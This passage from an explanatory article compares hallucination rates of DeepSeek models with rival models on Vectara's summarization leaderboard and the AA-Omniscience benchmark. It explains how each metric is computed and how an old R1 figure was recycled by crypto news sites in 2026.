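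Vectara could separate these causes with fairly little work. Rescoring the original summaries with HHEM-2.3 would isolate the effect of the detector, and running R1 and V3 on the original documents with the new prompt would isolate the effect of the prompt's wording. Vectara's announcement includes neither test.

These explanations do not fully account for the difference between the models. R1 still hallucinates in nearly twice as many summaries as V3 when the test uses more than nine times as many articles and explicitly bans outside knowledge. The earlier fourfold difference seems to have depended on short excerpts, a loosely worded prompt and a detector that missed many of V3's errors.

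### V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released V4 Pro and a smaller model, V4 Flash, in April 2026. In its announcement, the company promoted their programming, reasoning and world knowledge, and their ability to process a million tokens at once. In September it released V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and a new design that uses fewer of them to read text than to write it. DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4.1 Flash scored higher than V4 Pro on benchmarks, and credited new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning.

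DeepSeek's headline claims for these models are about ability, speed and cost. It had claimed that R1-0528 reduced hallucinations by 45% to 50%, but it did not present either of these releases as a reduction in hallucinations.

On Vectara's test, V4.1 Flash's hallucination rate is about half V4 Pro's 8.6%. The difference is 4.4 points, or more than ten standard errors. DeepSeek changed the architecture, pre-training and post-training together, so the leaderboard does not show which change caused the difference. V4 Pro's rate is also higher than V3's 6.1%, even though V4 Pro is much newer and more capable.

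The V4 Pro result is for an early version of the model, since CodingFleet, a website that compares AI models, already listed it at 8.6% in a May 2026 copy of Vectara's rates. The 4.2% for V4.1 Flash could be for either the original weights of 9 September or a minor update of 17 October. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, lists both, and the leaderboard is dated five days after the update.

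DeepSeek announced in its developer notes that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready. Unlike the switch from V3 to V3-0324 in March 2025, this automatic change moved users to a model with a lower hallucination rate.

#### Comparison with other companies' models

The same leaderboard includes current models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Company | Hallucination rate | Approximate 95% range |
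|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 12.1% | 11.4% to 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.9% | 9.2% to 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.7% | 8.1% to 9.3% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 8.6% | 8.0% to 9.2% |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 4.2% | 3.7% to 4.7% |

V4 Pro has the same hallucination rate as GPT-6 Astra, and V4.1 Flash has less than half the rate of any other company's model in the table. Even R1, at 11.3%, is no worse than Gemini 4 Argon, since the 0.8-point difference between them is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

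Some powerful models have had high rates on this test since Vectara introduced it. At that time, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara also noted that several reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and R1, were above 10%. These models may be more likely to draw conclusions from a text, which the prompt forbids, but Vectara did not test this. The comparison between V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash shows that a more capable model does not necessarily have a higher rate.

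### AA-Omniscience and guessing without a source

V4.1 Flash does much worse on a test of whether models admit when they do not know something. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Models get factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and have no document to consult.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines the benchmark's hallucination rate as follows:

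hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or getting part of it right. It can be very high even for a model that makes few mistakes. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, although it made twice as many errors.

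The benchmark's main score does include correct answers. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and declining costs nothing. In its article introducing the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage guessing. If a guess has a probability q of being right, it adds q points on average to a test that counts only correct answers, so guessing always pays. With a penalty of one point for an error, the average gain is:

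q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only if q is more than one half, so a model should decline whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

#### DeepSeek's results

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 94% for V4 Pro and 96% for V4 Flash. V4 Pro's main score was −10. If a is its share of correct answers, the two published figures determine a:

a − 0.94 × (1 − a) = −0.10, so a ≈ 0.43

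V4 Pro thus answered about 43% of the questions correctly and 53% incorrectly. On about 3%, it declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer.

An update to V4 Flash in July lowered its hallucination rate by 11 points to 84%, while its accuracy stayed at 37%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The rate fell because the updated model left somewhat more questions unanswered.

The rate for V4.1 Flash changed more, falling from 96.5% for the September model to 64.1% for the October model. However, Artificial Analysis tested the September model on version 1 of the benchmark and the October model on version 1.1, from which it had removed questions that had become too easy.

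Removing easy questions should lower a model's accuracy but have little effect on its hallucination rate, because the model answered most of those questions correctly and the formula for the rate excludes correct answers. The new question set is therefore unlikely to account for most of the 32-point drop. A different grader is also an unlikely cause, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new grading model on 6 August, before either version of V4.1 Flash existed. Testing the September version on version 1.1 would give a firm answer.

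#### How one model can do well on one test and badly on the other

The October version of V4.1 Flash still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on nearly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience (4%) but a rate of 12.1% on Vectara's test.

| Model | Vectara, new test set | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
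|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash | 4.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 4% |

These results are compatible because the tasks require different abilities. To summarize an article faithfully, a model has to restate what the article says without adding anything. On AA-Omniscience, it has to answer from memory and judge whether each answer is reliable enough to give.

Suppose someone asks V4.1 Flash when a small company was founded. Without a document, it may give a plausible but wrong year, which AA-Omniscience would count as a hallucination. If the user supplies an article that contains the year, the model can repeat it. Gemini 4 Argon might decline to answer without the article, but might add a conclusion that the text does not state when summarizing it.

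The two benchmarks also define errors differently. Vectara counts a true fact as an error if it isn't in the source document, whereas AA-Omniscience never counts a correct fact from memory as an error. Vectara divides by all of a model's summaries, but AA-Omniscience uses a different denominator, so V4.1 Flash's 64.1% does not mean that about two thirds of its answers are false.

Vectara's test is closer to retrieval-augmented generation when the search has found the right documents. When it has not, the model must detect that the answer is missing, which neither benchmark measures directly. Lech Mazur's test, which uses questions that the supplied article does not answer, is a better guide to this situation, but its August 2025 results predate the V4 models.

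### The 14.3% figure returns in May 2026

In May 2026, several news sites reported R1's 14.3% hallucination rate as if it were new, although Vectara had published it in January 2025. Their source was an 11 May article by BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site. Cryptonewz's *DeepSeek-R1 Hallucinates 4x More Than V3*, a copy of that article, doesn't mention the figure's date. It also refers to the "eventual successors to R1", although DeepSeek had by then released R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2-Exp and V4.

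Other outlets made it harder to tell that the figure was old. TokenPost's *DeepSeek R1 Hallucination Risk Raises Concerns for Crypto AI Agent Tokens* attributed it to "new benchmark data", and Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, called R1 DeepSeek's "latest reasoning model". Vectara had replaced the test that produced the 14.3% figure about six months earlier. The new leaderboard already listed V4 Pro, a current DeepSeek model, at 8.6%.

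The articles used the figure to warn that AI agents that trade cryptocurrencies or promote them on social media could invent a partnership or a contract address and lose real money. Any language model carries that risk, but a test of news summaries does not measure how often it occurs. The copy of the BeInCrypto article does not identify a trading agent that runs on R1.

The copy also includes a warning that one hallucinated fact early in a chain of thought can spread through every later step. Vectara's own experiment gives little reason to think this explains R1's 14.3% hallucination rate, because V3 did not hallucinate more when it worked from R1's reasoning.
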